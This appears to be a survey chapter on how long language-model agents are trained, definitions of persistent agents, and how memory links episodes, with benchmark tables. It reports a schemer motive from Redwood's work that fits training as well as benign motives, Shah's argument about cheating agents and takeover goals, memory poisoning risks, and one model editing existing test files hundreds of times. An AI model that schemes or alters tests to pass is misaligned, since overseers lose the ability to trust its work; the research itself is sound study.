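Most work on training language-model agents aims to reward them over longer periods. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that a single training attempt now routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns. The longer the attempt, the harder it is to work out which actions earned the final reward.

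Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, extended the training period across episodes on purpose. Their method, LaMer, gives an agent up to three attempts at the same task. The environment resets after each failure, but the agent keeps its history and a written reflection on what went wrong. Training credits the start of the first attempt with

G = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

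where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns from the three attempts. By the usual definition these are three episodes, but the incentivised episode covers all of them.

The table shows the percentage of tasks a small open model solved in two puzzle games and a simulated shop after training with LaMer or with the best ordinary method.

| Task | First attempt, ordinary | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, ordinary | Within three attempts, LaMer |
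|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent did worse at first and much better by the end. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, with the agent using early attempts to gather information for later ones. The agent gave up reward early to get more later, as in the game of Krueger and colleagues, but here the researchers wanted this behavior. Giving more weight to later attempts did not always help. A weighting factor of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 for Minesweeper.

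Training can also make an agent value consequences that come after a context reset. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) treats each stretch between resets as an episode, but it takes the reward from the last episode, which contains the answer, and passes it back to all the earlier ones. Training therefore rewards the agent for writing handoff notes that are useful after its context is gone.

All these tasks are short compared with a week of work, but developers may not need week-long training episodes to build an agent that works for a week. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that lengthening the horizon alone made training unstable. Models trained with shorter horizons were more stable and did better on longer versions of their tasks. Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot likewise kept going for much longer than its training episodes. In both cases a skill carried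 over to longer runs, but this is weaker evidence about whether goals would carry over too.

### Finding the training period from outside

Outsiders can often observe how long an agent runs, but developers seldom publish the period over which they rewarded it in training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods, and discusses models whose actions may take hours, days or weeks. OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, but did not state how long the training episodes were.

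In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah used the length of training tasks to argue against expecting dangerous long-term goals. Shah heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is the senior author of the MONA paper. He expects companies to run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", not over a year. He argues that an agent that learned to cheat under such training would most likely try to get a high score within the same week or month, while taking over the world requires much longer-term goals. Shah considers it plausible, but not the default, that deception learned on short tasks would generalise to long ones.

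This is a reasonable starting assumption, though it rests on one researcher's expectation about future training. It also covers only direct updates. If a company keeps training an agent on its conversations with users, what the agent does today can change the data it is trained on next month. Whether this rewards the agent for influencing that data depends on the details of the training algorithm, as the Q-learning experiments showed.

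Even knowing exactly how an agent was trained would not settle what it values. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that can fit training equally well. An agent may seek influence over how the deployed system behaves, or something closely tied to that influence, such as reward. It may be a schemer that wants the influence for some further purpose. Or it may have a patchwork of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. If agents of all three kinds earn the same reward, neither the length of the training episode nor the scores can show which kind a given agent is.

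## How do researchers define a persistent agent?

Most definitions of a persistent agent from 2026 start from the state the agent saves from one run to the next, but they differ on what else is required. Saved state is easier to check than an agent's values, because an observer can delete the saved files and see whether the agent behaves differently.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) defines a persistent personal agent as a long-running assistant that keeps its identity, memory and tool access across sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants that people reach through messaging apps, is a typical case. According to the paper, the harness for such an assistant copies a set of text files into the prompt at the start of each session. These files contain the assistant's persona, facts about its owner,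 long-term knowledge and a list of background jobs. The assistant can edit them, so one session can change how the next one begins. Other researchers drop some of the paper's requirements or add new ones.

### Continuous running

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared the definitions then in use and proposed their own, which requires every agent to run continuously and its output to affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets both requirements. A payroll program fails the first because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again", and it normally fails the second too.

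By this standard, the morning agent from the earlier examples, which a scheduler wakes for two minutes a day, looks much like the payroll program. But the test was hard to apply even in 1996. One of Franklin and Graesser's examples, a file-tidying agent called Sumpy, has a component that puts it to sleep when the computer is busy. Presumably this differs from a coma because Sumpy's own rule determines when it sleeps, while the payroll program runs only when somebody calls it. The test is even harder to apply to language models, because a model computes only while the harness is calling it. On a strict reading, no language-model agent runs continuously.

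### Always-on agents

Ding and colleagues reject running time as a criterion. They define an always-on agent as one whose choices at a given moment depend on state accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. Continuous running is therefore neither necessary, as the morning agent shows, nor sufficient, as the message filter shows. A system is always-on if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a persistent identity, so that people can recover the same agent after an interruption and hold it accountable for what it did before.
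2. It owns durable state that it can change and that outlives the interaction in which it arose.
3. It can use that state in later actions. Notes that an agent writes but never reads do not count.

The state can include things people wouldn't normally call memories. A half-finished purchase, a saved credential and a rule for when to send an alert all count, because each can affect what the agent does next.

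Ding and colleagues add an obligation for agents whose state has serious consequences, though they do not use it to classify systems. Such an agent should be able to show what information it had, when it had it and why it acted. People should also be able to repair the effects of incorrect state. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey describe any way to roll back decisions that stored state affected. Ding and colleagues accept that short-lived state does not need rollback, but argue that credentials, learned procedures and lists of open tasks are not short-lived.

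Researchers refine the definition by comparing always-on agents with five other kinds of system. However long or difficult its tasks are, an episodic agent cannot make a mistake because of something it saved last month, so tests built around single tasks cannot detect such mistakes.

A long-context model does not select what goes into its window and keeps none of it afterwards. Retrieval systems base their answers on passages they look up in a lasting external collection, but people normally curate that collection and the system only reads it. An agent that fills its own store runs the added risk of saving a false claim from an untrusted web page or continuing to use a fact that is no longer true.

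Memory-augmented agents write to such a store themselves, so Ding and colleagues count them as always-on. MemGPT, for example, moves information between the context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk. Ding and colleagues criticize these systems for handling saving and recall but neglecting control. For instance, a user may delete a record while a summary of it remains elsewhere.

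Many personalised assistants are also always-on, but Ding and colleagues treat personalisation as one use of persistent state, not as its definition. If a user states a preference and later retracts it, an assistant that keeps following the old preference may score well on a test of preference-following even though it is doing the wrong thing.

Requiring the agent to own its state leads to some odd distinctions between assistants that behave alike. Suppose one user types "always answer in French" into a settings page that the assistant cannot edit, while another asks for the same thing in conversation and the assistant makes a note of it. Both users get French answers from then on, but only the second assistant has state that it can change. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an agent that writes its own records can corrupt them without anybody noticing.

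### What makes it the same agent

The identity condition raises the question of what has to stay the same, since companies often replace their models and users may move an assistant to a new computer or chat service. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) argue that the usual description of an agent as a model plus a harness explains what produces its current behaviour, but not what makes two executions months apart belong to the same agent.

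They define the lasting part of an agent as

P = (I, M, B)

where I is a record of its identity, M is its memory and unfinished work, and B is its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the computer are all replaceable. In a simple move to new equipment, I and B stay at the same version, while M may grow but must continue from the earlier memory. Developers can also revise the body or the identity record, as long as they do so through an authorised process that leaves a traceable history.

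A name or serial number is not enough to identify a persistent agent, because somebody could copy its files to two servers. Both copies would have the same identifier, and each could send emails as the original. Zhao and Zhao therefore require that only one copy at a time has the authority to continue the agent's work. Their procedure blocks the old copy before the new one starts. This works only among copies that follow the rules, so stopping a stolen copy with working passwords would take outside measures, such as cancelling the passwords.

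Zhao and Zhao tested the idea with their own system, Enoch. One installed agent kept its identity record, memory, code version and task history when they changed its host, changed its chat service, and switched its model and harness together from Codex to Claude. In a supervised study, they moved tasks from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison tasks that stayed on one system.

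These results are about record-keeping. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaves the same way after it moves to another model, so a safety test of an agent on one model may reveal little about the "same" agent on another.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, likewise treats persistence as a property of saved state rather than model weights. Its software writes the agent's profile to an identity file once, then starts 32 new conversations that share the saved state but no dialogue history. The questions do not repeat the profile, so the agent has to get it from the file.

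### Long tasks and long-lived settings

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Agents in the Large*. They borrow a distinction from 1970s software engineering between programming in the small (writing a single module) and programming in the large (organising the relations among many modules). A system can fail even when every module works correctly, for example because two modules rely on incompatible assumptions.

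Dou and colleagues see a similar gap between doing tasks well and serving somebody well over a long period. They call an agent "in the small" if the largest thing its architecture organises is a single task. Such an agent may work for many hours, remember earlier tasks and reuse procedures it has learned, as long as it does so only to serve the task at hand. A persistent agent, or "agent in the large", must also manage conditions that outlast any one task.

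A long-horizon task has one objective and ends when it is resolved. A long-lived setting consists of the users, files, rules, decisions and procedures that still have effects after individual tasks end, so it covers many objectives. But the agents that Jin and colleagues call "long-lived" may pursue a single objective.

Dou and colleagues call the tasks of looking after a setting "lifecycle tasks". Each is a bounded task whose main purpose is to maintain or improve something that later tasks depend on. Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare a report and to use the same format for all future reports. Preparing the report is an episodic task, which ends when the user has the report. Saving the format is a lifecycle task, which ends when the preference is in place for later reports. The type of task doesn't depend on who initiates it, so a one-off summary that an agent offers without being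 asked is still an episodic task.

Another of their examples is an agent that files expense reports on a website. After the site changes its layout, the agent's submissions keep failing. One failure could be an accident, but repeated failures after a redesign suggest that the stored procedure is out of date. The agent then gives itself a lifecycle task to inspect the new layout, revise the procedure and submit a test report. Before accepting the revision, it replays the new procedure on the kinds of report that worked before, and restores the old version if the new one fails.

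An agent in the large therefore has to notice changes between tasks as well as during them. If it checks for changes only during tasks, it may not discover the redesign until the next submission fails. Jin and colleagues provide some evidence that this is hard to design for. They tested eight models and found that the best way of deciding when to act varied between tasks, and sometimes between models.

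This definition's main weakness is that it describes a design hardly anybody has built. Dou and colleagues propose an architecture called Pera but report no experiments with it. They compare it with four existing designs on an imagined project, and only Pera creates lifecycle tasks. But they do point to existing systems that implement parts of such a design, such as agents that rewrite their own tools.

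### Does memory make an agent persistent?

An agent that merely has memory counts as persistent under one of the two definitions but not the other. One of the designs Dou and colleagues compare is A-MEM, which stores an agent's experience as linked notes. In their imagined project, a user trains one model and is about to train another of a different type, for which the agent's rules for spotting faults will no longer be right. An agent with A-MEM can look up the earlier results once the new training begins, but nothing in the system prompts it to revise those rules beforehand, so Dou and colleagues class it as an agent in the small. Under Ding and colleagues' conditions, it would be always-on because it saves durable notes and acts on them later. Ding and colleagues explicitly include assistants with saved conversational memory in their list of qualifying systems.

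Part of the disagreement is only about words, since "always-on" and "in the large" are different labels for different purposes. But the choice of definition affects which risks researchers can see. Suppose an agent saves a false note in March and acts on it in June. Ding and colleagues wrote their definition to catch this kind of failure, whereas Dou and colleagues' classification puts this agent in the same group as one that forgets everything. Suppose another agent has a complete record of a procedure's failures but never fixes the procedure. Dou and colleagues' classification separates this agent from one that would fix it, and Ding and colleagues' definition doesn't.

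Ding and colleagues' definition is therefore more useful for deciding which systems need controls on stored information, while Dou and colleagues' is more useful for working out what a long-serving assistant still lacks. The broader meaning of "persistent" seems the better default, because stored state can cause harm whether or not the agent maintains it, and the narrower class already has a name, "agent in the large".

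The boundary of the narrower class is also unclear, because an agent can perform lifecycle tasks on request without being an agent in the large. For example, a chat assistant completes a lifecycle task when it saves a user's instruction that reports should always include a table, but it may have no process for detecting outdated preferences or deciding when to review them.

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) also rejects running time as the criterion and instead requires both state and "drive" to persist across executions. Drive is whatever determines whether the current behaviour should continue, stop or change. In today's agents, the harness mostly supplies drive through schedules, retry limits and stopping rules that people write in advance.

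Shkolnikov's experiment tested only whether a drive could arise without a stated goal. Very simple controllers steered a body in a simulated dish, and those that kept it near food lasted longer and left more copies. The controllers came to keep the body near food although nobody gave them that objective. In one version, they did this in a way Shkolnikov had not intended, by constantly pushing backward without using their sensors. Shkolnikov has not yet combined such a drive with a language model.

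### Persistence as several properties

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, avoid a single yes-or-no test. They divide persistence into six properties:

| Property | What lasts |
|---|---|
| Interaction persistence | The conversation, from one turn to the next |
| Task persistence | Work that can pause, resume or continue in the background |
| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier encounters |
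| Skill persistence | Procedures learned on earlier tasks |
| Environmental persistence | The state of the world while the agent is not looking |
| Authority persistence | Credentials or permission to act after the original interaction |

A system can have some of these properties without the others. In *Generative Agents*, an experiment with 25 simulated characters in a game-like world, the characters remembered events and planned their days around them. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built a library of programs for the skills it had learned. Neither system had standing permission to act in the real world.

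Zhu and Cai consider durable permission a different kind of risk from durable memory. An agent that holds a company credit card can do more damage, even if it remembers nothing, than one that remembers every purchase but must ask before each new one. If an agent can change live systems on a schedule, the rules may change between runs while its permission stays the same. Zhu and Cai therefore call for explicit conditions for renewing or withdrawing permission, along with spending limits and records for auditors.

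They recommend reporting persistence "object by object" instead of inferring it from a label like "long-term agent". This is probably the best way to describe a particular product, because the reader learns exactly what lasts. It leaves open how many of the six properties make an agent persistent, and environmental persistence arguably describes the surroundings rather than the agent.

An agent's responsibility can also persist. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) classifies work by whether the agent's responsibility ends when it delivers a result. Responsibility may end at delivery even after a very long run. An agent that must keep an online service within certain limits for a quarter may need only a short run each week, but it remains responsible for the whole quarter.

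Responsibility can also stay open within a single task. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent fills in a purchase order while budget changes arrive in a team chat, so it has to revisit entries it has already made. Their test classifies the job rather than the software, so the same agent could have persistent work one day and not the next. The test is most useful to people delegating work, because they need to know when the agent may stop.

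### The assumptions behind a session

Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, compares session-based with long-running systems by what their designers can take for granted.

| | Assumption in a session | What a long-running agent needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It is still fresh | A way to detect and revise outdated beliefs |
| Actions | They can be safely repeated | A record of what has already happened |
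| Goals | They remain valid | A check on whether each goal still applies |

The assumption about actions is that they are idempotent, meaning that doing one twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but paying an invoice is not. If an agent stops partway through a job that includes a payment, it must find out whether the payment went through before it tries again.

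Shen argues that saved text alone cannot solve these problems. Suppose an agent resumes work with the instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval may be current, or a later decision may have replaced it. If the saved record omits dates and later changes, the two cases look identical to the model. It must act the same way in both, so Shen concludes that it will be wrong in at least one.

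This argument does not hold for an agent that can look up the approval again, since it could do so in both cases and be right each time. The problem remains when the agent cannot check or when checking everything would take too long.

Replacing an agent's model can also cause problems, even if every saved record stays the same. The new model may rely on old notes more than the previous one did, or interpret a stored goal differently. The agent would still be the same one by Zhao and Zhao's standard.

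Shen's assumptions do not fail at any particular run length. A two-minute session can pay an invoice twice if the connection drops, while a 20-hour run on a private copy of some code may never encounter an outdated fact. Shen therefore limits the claim to settings where facts can go stale, the effects of actions add up, goals can expire, and developers can change the model or the harness independently. The comparison is more useful as a checklist than as a way to sort agents by duration.

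### Verdicts on the five systems

The table applies these definitions to the five example systems. "Always-on" is Ding and colleagues' test, "in the large" is Dou and colleagues' test, and "responsibility" is Xu and colleagues' test. The last two columns use Zhu and Cai's properties and Shen's assumptions.

| System | Always-on? | In the large? | Responsibility open after delivery? | What persists | Assumptions most at risk |
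|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Coding agent, 20 hours | No | No | No | Task and authority, for 20 hours | Repeatable actions, if the run is interrupted |
| (b) Morning agent | Yes | Only if it also maintains its notes and procedures | Yes, if the daily job is an ongoing duty | Memory and authority | All three |
| (c) Chat assistant | Yes | Probably not | No | Memory | Fresh information |
| (d) Message filter | No | No | Yes | Authority | Valid goals |
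| (e) Ten-day project | Unclear | Not if it is a single task | No | Task and authority, for ten days | All three |

Only the coding agent clearly fails all three yes-or-no tests, although its single run is far longer than any run of the morning agent or the chat assistant.

If the morning agent's notes only record yesterday's results for use today, the agent is always-on but still an agent in the small. If it also spends some mornings checking whether its notes and procedures are still right, it begins to do what Dou and colleagues require.

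The message filter has no memory, but it has lasting permission to delete messages and a task that continues for months. Its instructions may also go out of date, for example when the company changes its rules on acceptable content.

Ding and colleagues' examples make the filter harder to classify than their definition suggests. They count agents with durable credentials as always-on because such permissions affect later actions. The filter still seems to fall outside their definition, since it did not acquire its permission through experience and cannot change it. However it is classified, it can harm people by wrongly deleting their messages.

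It is unclear whether the agent in the ten-day project is persistent, because two parts of Ding and colleagues' account conflict. The agent meets all three conditions, since it recovers after each restart and acts on files it wrote earlier. But their short definition requires state from outside the current task, which the agent lacks if its operators delete the files after each project.

Dou and colleagues' test has a similar difficulty. The imagined project in their comparison also involves developing a model, and they divide it into four tasks because each stage has its own objective and end point. Dividing the ten-day project the same way would make it a long-lived setting, and the agent could qualify by maintaining whatever the stages share. Whether the agent qualifies therefore depends on how one counts tasks, even though it does the same work.

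## How does memory of past runs join separate episodes together?

There is no need to count tasks if one asks only whether two particular runs are separate. They are if, given the current input and environment, the earlier run makes no difference to the agent's choice of action in the later one:

P(action | input, environment, earlier run) = P(action | input, environment)

The test compares probabilities because a language model may act differently each time it gets the same prompt. Applying it means repeating the later task many times with the agent's records in place and many times with them deleted, then comparing what the agent does. Ding and colleagues describe this kind of separateness when they write that resetting an agent after each task "makes the past irrelevant".

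The message filter's runs pass this test. The morning agent's runs and the wake-ups of the ten-day project do not.

The test needs a rule for what belongs to the environment, because an agent's notes file may sit on the same disk as the code it is working on. The test holds the environment fixed, so every agent with a notes file would pass if the file counted as environment. A workable rule is to count records kept for the agent's own later use as part of the agent, and whatever anyone doing the task would find there as part of the environment. Some cases remain unclear, such as a helper script that an agent leaves in its home folder.

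### What carries information past a reset

In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory inside the model, such as its weights, from memory outside it, such as text records and search indexes. Changes the agent makes to its surroundings can also carry information to later runs.

| Carrier | What it holds | When the agent uses it | What gets lost |
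|---|---|---|---|
| Compacted history | A summary of the conversation so far | At every later model call | Details the summary leaves out |
| Note files | Whatever the agent or harness chose to record | Usually when a run starts | Anything unrecorded when the last run stopped |
| Searchable store | Facts or passages from earlier runs | When a search finds them | Details dropped in writing, and records the search misses |
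| Saved procedures | Steps or code that worked before | When a new task looks similar | The conditions under which they worked |
| Updated weights | Changes to the model's parameters | At every model call | Most particulars, and which run they came from |
| Changed environment | The effects of earlier actions | When the agent looks or acts there | The reasons for those actions, and attempts that left no trace |

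Compaction usually serves a single task, but if the harness keeps one session open for many tasks, a summary also passes from one task to the next. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, gave coding agents up to 40 tasks in one session. After several tasks in the same code, DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote only 29% as much as when it started each task fresh. In the two tasks after each compaction, this rose to 46%, with no improvement in its success rate. The agent apparently had to rediscover things that the summary had dropped.

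How well note files connect episodes depends largely on when the harness makes the agent write and read them. In the system of Nijkamp and colleagues, the harness prevents a session from ending until the agent has saved a checkpoint. In the next session, the agent reads the checkpoint, then the person's standing decisions, the plan, the open questions and the records of current experiments. If a running journal is newer than the checkpoint, the agent relies on the journal. The files have size limits, and the agent rewrites them to describe the current state, so they are a poor record of how that state came about.

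Searchable stores differ in how much they alter what they save. Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared ten memory systems in *Agent Memory*. One of the simplest systems splits the history into chunks and adds them unchanged to a keyword index. Mem0 has a model rewrite the conversation as short facts, then decide whether to add each one to the store or use it to update or delete an older fact. This can remove outdated information, but a mistaken update can destroy a correct fact. In a system called Letta, the agent decides when to search, so it may never look for a record that would have helped. Writing to the store can also be slow, and if a new session starts before the last one has been processed, the agent must wait or work from old memory.

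*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a saved procedure, or skill, can include the order of tool calls, intermediate checks and ways to recover from errors. It can also include a hidden mistake. In one session that Froger and colleagues recorded, a personal assistant wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The assistant kept the script in its home folder and reused it on later tasks, whether or not the user had more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had such a fixed limit and 86.7% with scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since nobody assigned the scripts at random.

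When memory of past runs is stored in updated weights, the agent doesn't have to search for it, because the weights affect everything the model does. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that knowledge stored this way is imprecise and hard to inspect or correct. For an operator, removing what a model learned from one run is much harder than deleting a notes file.

### When the environment carries the past

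In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a changed environment separately from the effect of memory. They assembled 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects, nearly all with three bugs each, and had seven models fix them in order. The models fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when the code already contained the correct human fixes for all earlier bugs. They fixed 36.5% when the code contained the agent's own earlier fixes and the agent started a new conversation for each bug. When the agent kept both its own fixes and the conversation, they fixed 36.9%.

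The table gives the percentage fixed at each position in the three-bug chains, averaged over the models, with a harness that summarised long conversations.

| Position in chain | Correct earlier fixes | Agent's own fixes, new conversation | Agent's own fixes, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bug | 58.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Second bug | 66.0 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Third bug | 68.4 | 20.6 | 22.0 |

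The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since the models did slightly better on them when the earlier fixes were correct. With a simpler harness that kept the full conversation, 48% of the failures on later bugs were on bugs the same model could fix from a correct starting point. The earlier fix had usually left out a necessary change rather than changed too much. Some of these omissions may have been unavoidable, because the tests sometimes required behaviour that the earlier bug reports never mentioned.

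An agent that starts a new conversation for each bug passes the separateness test, because only the input and the current code affect its choices. Yet its own earlier work cut its success on the third bug by about 70%. Making an agent's tasks independent therefore requires restoring the environment as well as clearing the agent's memory.

### Memory and motive

Reinforcement learning researchers built agents that remember across episodes well before language-model agents existed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network, which passes a set of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next. Each trial was a series of episodes in the same environment, such as several attempts at one maze. When an episode ends, the environment returns to its start but the network keeps its hidden state. The hidden state resets only when a new trial begins in a new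 environment. At each step the network also receives its last action, the reward it earned and a signal of whether the episode has ended, so its hidden state can record what has worked so far.

Training maximises the total discounted reward over a trial, which is a series of episodes, rather than over each episode. It adjusts the weights slowly, across many trials, until the network can adapt quickly within a single trial through its hidden state alone. In the maze, the best strategy is therefore to explore efficiently during the first episode and then go straight to the target in the others.

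Duan and colleagues also tested the method on slot-machine problems, in which each episode is a single pull and the machines pay out with different, unknown probabilities. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strong method designed by mathematicians. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times, fewer than the Gittins index's 463.7. The LaMer method of Jiang and colleagues applies the same idea to language models, using written reflections instead of a hidden state.

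A small example shows why both memory and the training objective matter. In each episode, an agent chooses once between two options. Option A always pays 0.6. Option B's payoff is set once, to either 1 or 0 with equal probability, and stays the same in every episode.

An agent that plays a single episode should take A, because A is worth 0.6 and B is worth only 0.5 on average. If the agent plays ten episodes, remembers what happened and values the total, it should try B first. If B yields 1, the agent keeps choosing it and ends with 10. If B yields 0, the agent switches to A for the other nine episodes and ends with 5.4. The average is 7.7, compared with 6.0 for always taking A.

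| | Values only the current episode | Values the total over ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets between episodes | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Remembers between episodes | 6.0 | 7.7 |

An agent that values the total but forgets can't use what it learned from B, so it does best with A every time. An agent that remembers but values only the current episode also takes A every time, because B yields 0.1 less on average in that episode. An agent therefore needs both memory and an objective that counts later episodes to have a reason to try B. With both, trying B is worthwhile even if there are only two episodes, because the agent gives up an average of 0.1 once and gains an average of 0.2 in each later episode.

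Memory can join episodes even if the agent values only the reward in its current episode. Suppose a user tells the agent that B gives a reward of 1. If the agent remembers this, it will take B in the next episode. The episodes are no longer separate, because what happened in one affects what the agent does in the next, but the agent would still never give up reward in one episode to learn something for a later one.

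### A ten-day campaign held together by files

In Nijkamp and colleagues' project, only files linked one episode to the next, because nobody updated the model's weights. Over 211 wake-ups and 47 context resets, the agent referred 25 matters to a person. The person's answers went into the file of standing decisions, which the agent read at every wake-up, so it could keep working while the person was away.

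The agent's early notes changed later work. At one point, each step of a large training job took 958 seconds. The main agent listed six possible causes and gave new directions every half hour to another model session, which ran the trials and cut the time to 180 seconds. The resulting recipe then worked when cheaper models used it.

In a less clear-cut case, sessions that were supposed to watch a running job sometimes stopped before the job did, which could leave expensive hardware idle until the next wake-up. After the first time, a rule against this went into the instructions of every such session, but it happened again. The rule then became a check in the harness that prevented a session from stopping while its job was running, and the problem did not recur. The written note had led to a lasting fix, but the fix worked because software enforced it.

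The campaign succeeded, but it is a single deployment, which Nijkamp and colleagues call an existence proof rather than a benchmark. They did not repeat the project without the files, so we cannot tell how much the notes contributed.

### Agents with and without memory

In controlled comparisons of the same agent on the same tasks with and without memory, memory helps most clearly when later work depends on information that only earlier sessions contained. MemoryArena is a benchmark built from such sessions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that task completion on it fell from over 80% to about 45% when an agent that actively manages its memory was replaced with one that relies on a long context.

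In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 40 shopping tasks from the same benchmark, each with six connected purchases. They ran each model with three memory systems and with none. Agents completed 23.8% of the purchases without memory and 31.6% with Mem0, the best system. They almost never got all six purchases in a task right. GPT-5.5 gained most from memory, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had no reliable gain. The system that retrieved the most records helped least. The researchers started every task with an empty memory, so these results only concern memory between the steps of one task. The agents without memory also saw nothing of their earlier steps, so any useful record could have given the others an advantage.

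In many tests, memory of past runs helps even when an agent could solve each task without it. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared agents with and without memory on 17 tasks adapted from psychology experiments. Memory improved performance in 149 of 204 comparisons and reduced it in 45. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which stores corrections to past mistakes, raised average scores by 8 to 20 percentage points in four combinations of agent and model. ReasoningBank, an older system tested alongside it, first improved and then got worse as it stored lessons from more tasks.

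An average can hide tasks that the agent used to solve and now fails. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, counted such failures separately across eight sets of tasks, including household chores in a text-based world and customer service for a simulated shop. Without memory, the agent scored 79.5 on average. Three existing memory systems raised this to between 80.3 and 81.7. A new system called WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a record of the run it came from so that the agent can check it, reached 90.2.

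However, agents sometimes fail even without memory. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed in 9.7% of attempts at tasks it had usually solved before. With WikiTrace, the figure was 4.5%. Researchers who compare one run with memory to one run without it could therefore blame memory for failures that would have happened anyway.

To find failures caused by memory, Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. Most often the item was wrong. For example, one stored lesson was that a household task was finished once an object stood next to a lit lamp. The run it came from contradicted this, and an agent that followed the lesson stopped too early. Such errors arise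 easily because the system receives only a success or failure result for each run and has to guess which of its many actions mattered.

### Where memory does not help

The results are weaker for coding. *VibeMemBench* (2026) used 111 coding tasks, each chosen because some experience from the same project had helped an agent solve it in a preliminary test. Given that experience directly, four of five other models solved between 1.1 and 4.5 percentage points more tasks, and the fifth solved the same number. But when four existing memory systems had to find useful experience in the project's history themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and system did no better than having no memory, and the worst solved 5.5 percentage points fewer tasks. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but memory showed no clear benefit even on tasks whose selection should have favoured it.

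Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of relevant and irrelevant experience in *MemDev-Bench*. They took 133 coding tasks that an agent usually failed and let it work through earlier tasks from the same project first. New attempts succeeded 35.3% of the time without memory, and 40.4% with a memory system called A-Mem and only related earlier tasks. Memory added 11.4 points of new successes but lost 6.3 points of successes that the agent had achieved without it. Adding unrelated tasks to the history reduced the success rate to 38.1%. The failures came mainly from agents reusing a memory without checking whether it applied.

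They also gave the agent complete records of its earlier runs instead of extracts, which cut the number of steps from about 185 to between 113 and 142, apparently because the full records preserved how the agent had done things. But each task then required reading 16 to 33 million tokens, compared with about 6 million for A-Mem. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that leaving past experience in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems.

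Memory may help weaker agents more. *REM* (2026) reports that experience helped coding agents of middling ability but lowered the strongest ones' scores by several percentage points, though this is based on one run for each of five models. The pattern is less clear in *VibeMemBench*. Given experience known to be useful, a model that already solved 69.8% of the tasks gained 4.5 points, while one that solved 67.1% gained nothing.

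The effect of memory also depends on the type of task. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that condensed lessons could beat complete records on web tasks, but that on tool-use tasks several memory methods did worse than retrieving the most similar past runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that in long research projects, memory can keep an agent committed to an early misjudgement, or to a direction when a fresh start would have worked better.

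### Removing the reset

Most of these experiments add a memory system to an agent that otherwise starts afresh. Froger and colleagues instead stopped resetting the agent between ordinary tasks. Some tasks were personal-assistant errands on a simulated phone, up to 20 per session, and others were the coding tasks already mentioned. Before each coding task, they restored the project's code to the correct state, so an agent's bad edits could not affect later tasks as they can in ChainSWE.

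Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as with resets, but DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. All three models wrote up to 60% less. On coding tasks, they examined fewer files and started editing sooner. Skipping familiar files did little harm for Opus and GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad, hasty edits and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times when it started fresh.

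GPT-5.4 also became less reliable, although its average score on the coding tasks barely changed. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. All three models still did worse than with resets when a larger context window let sessions keep up to 900,000 tokens of history without compaction, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1 points.

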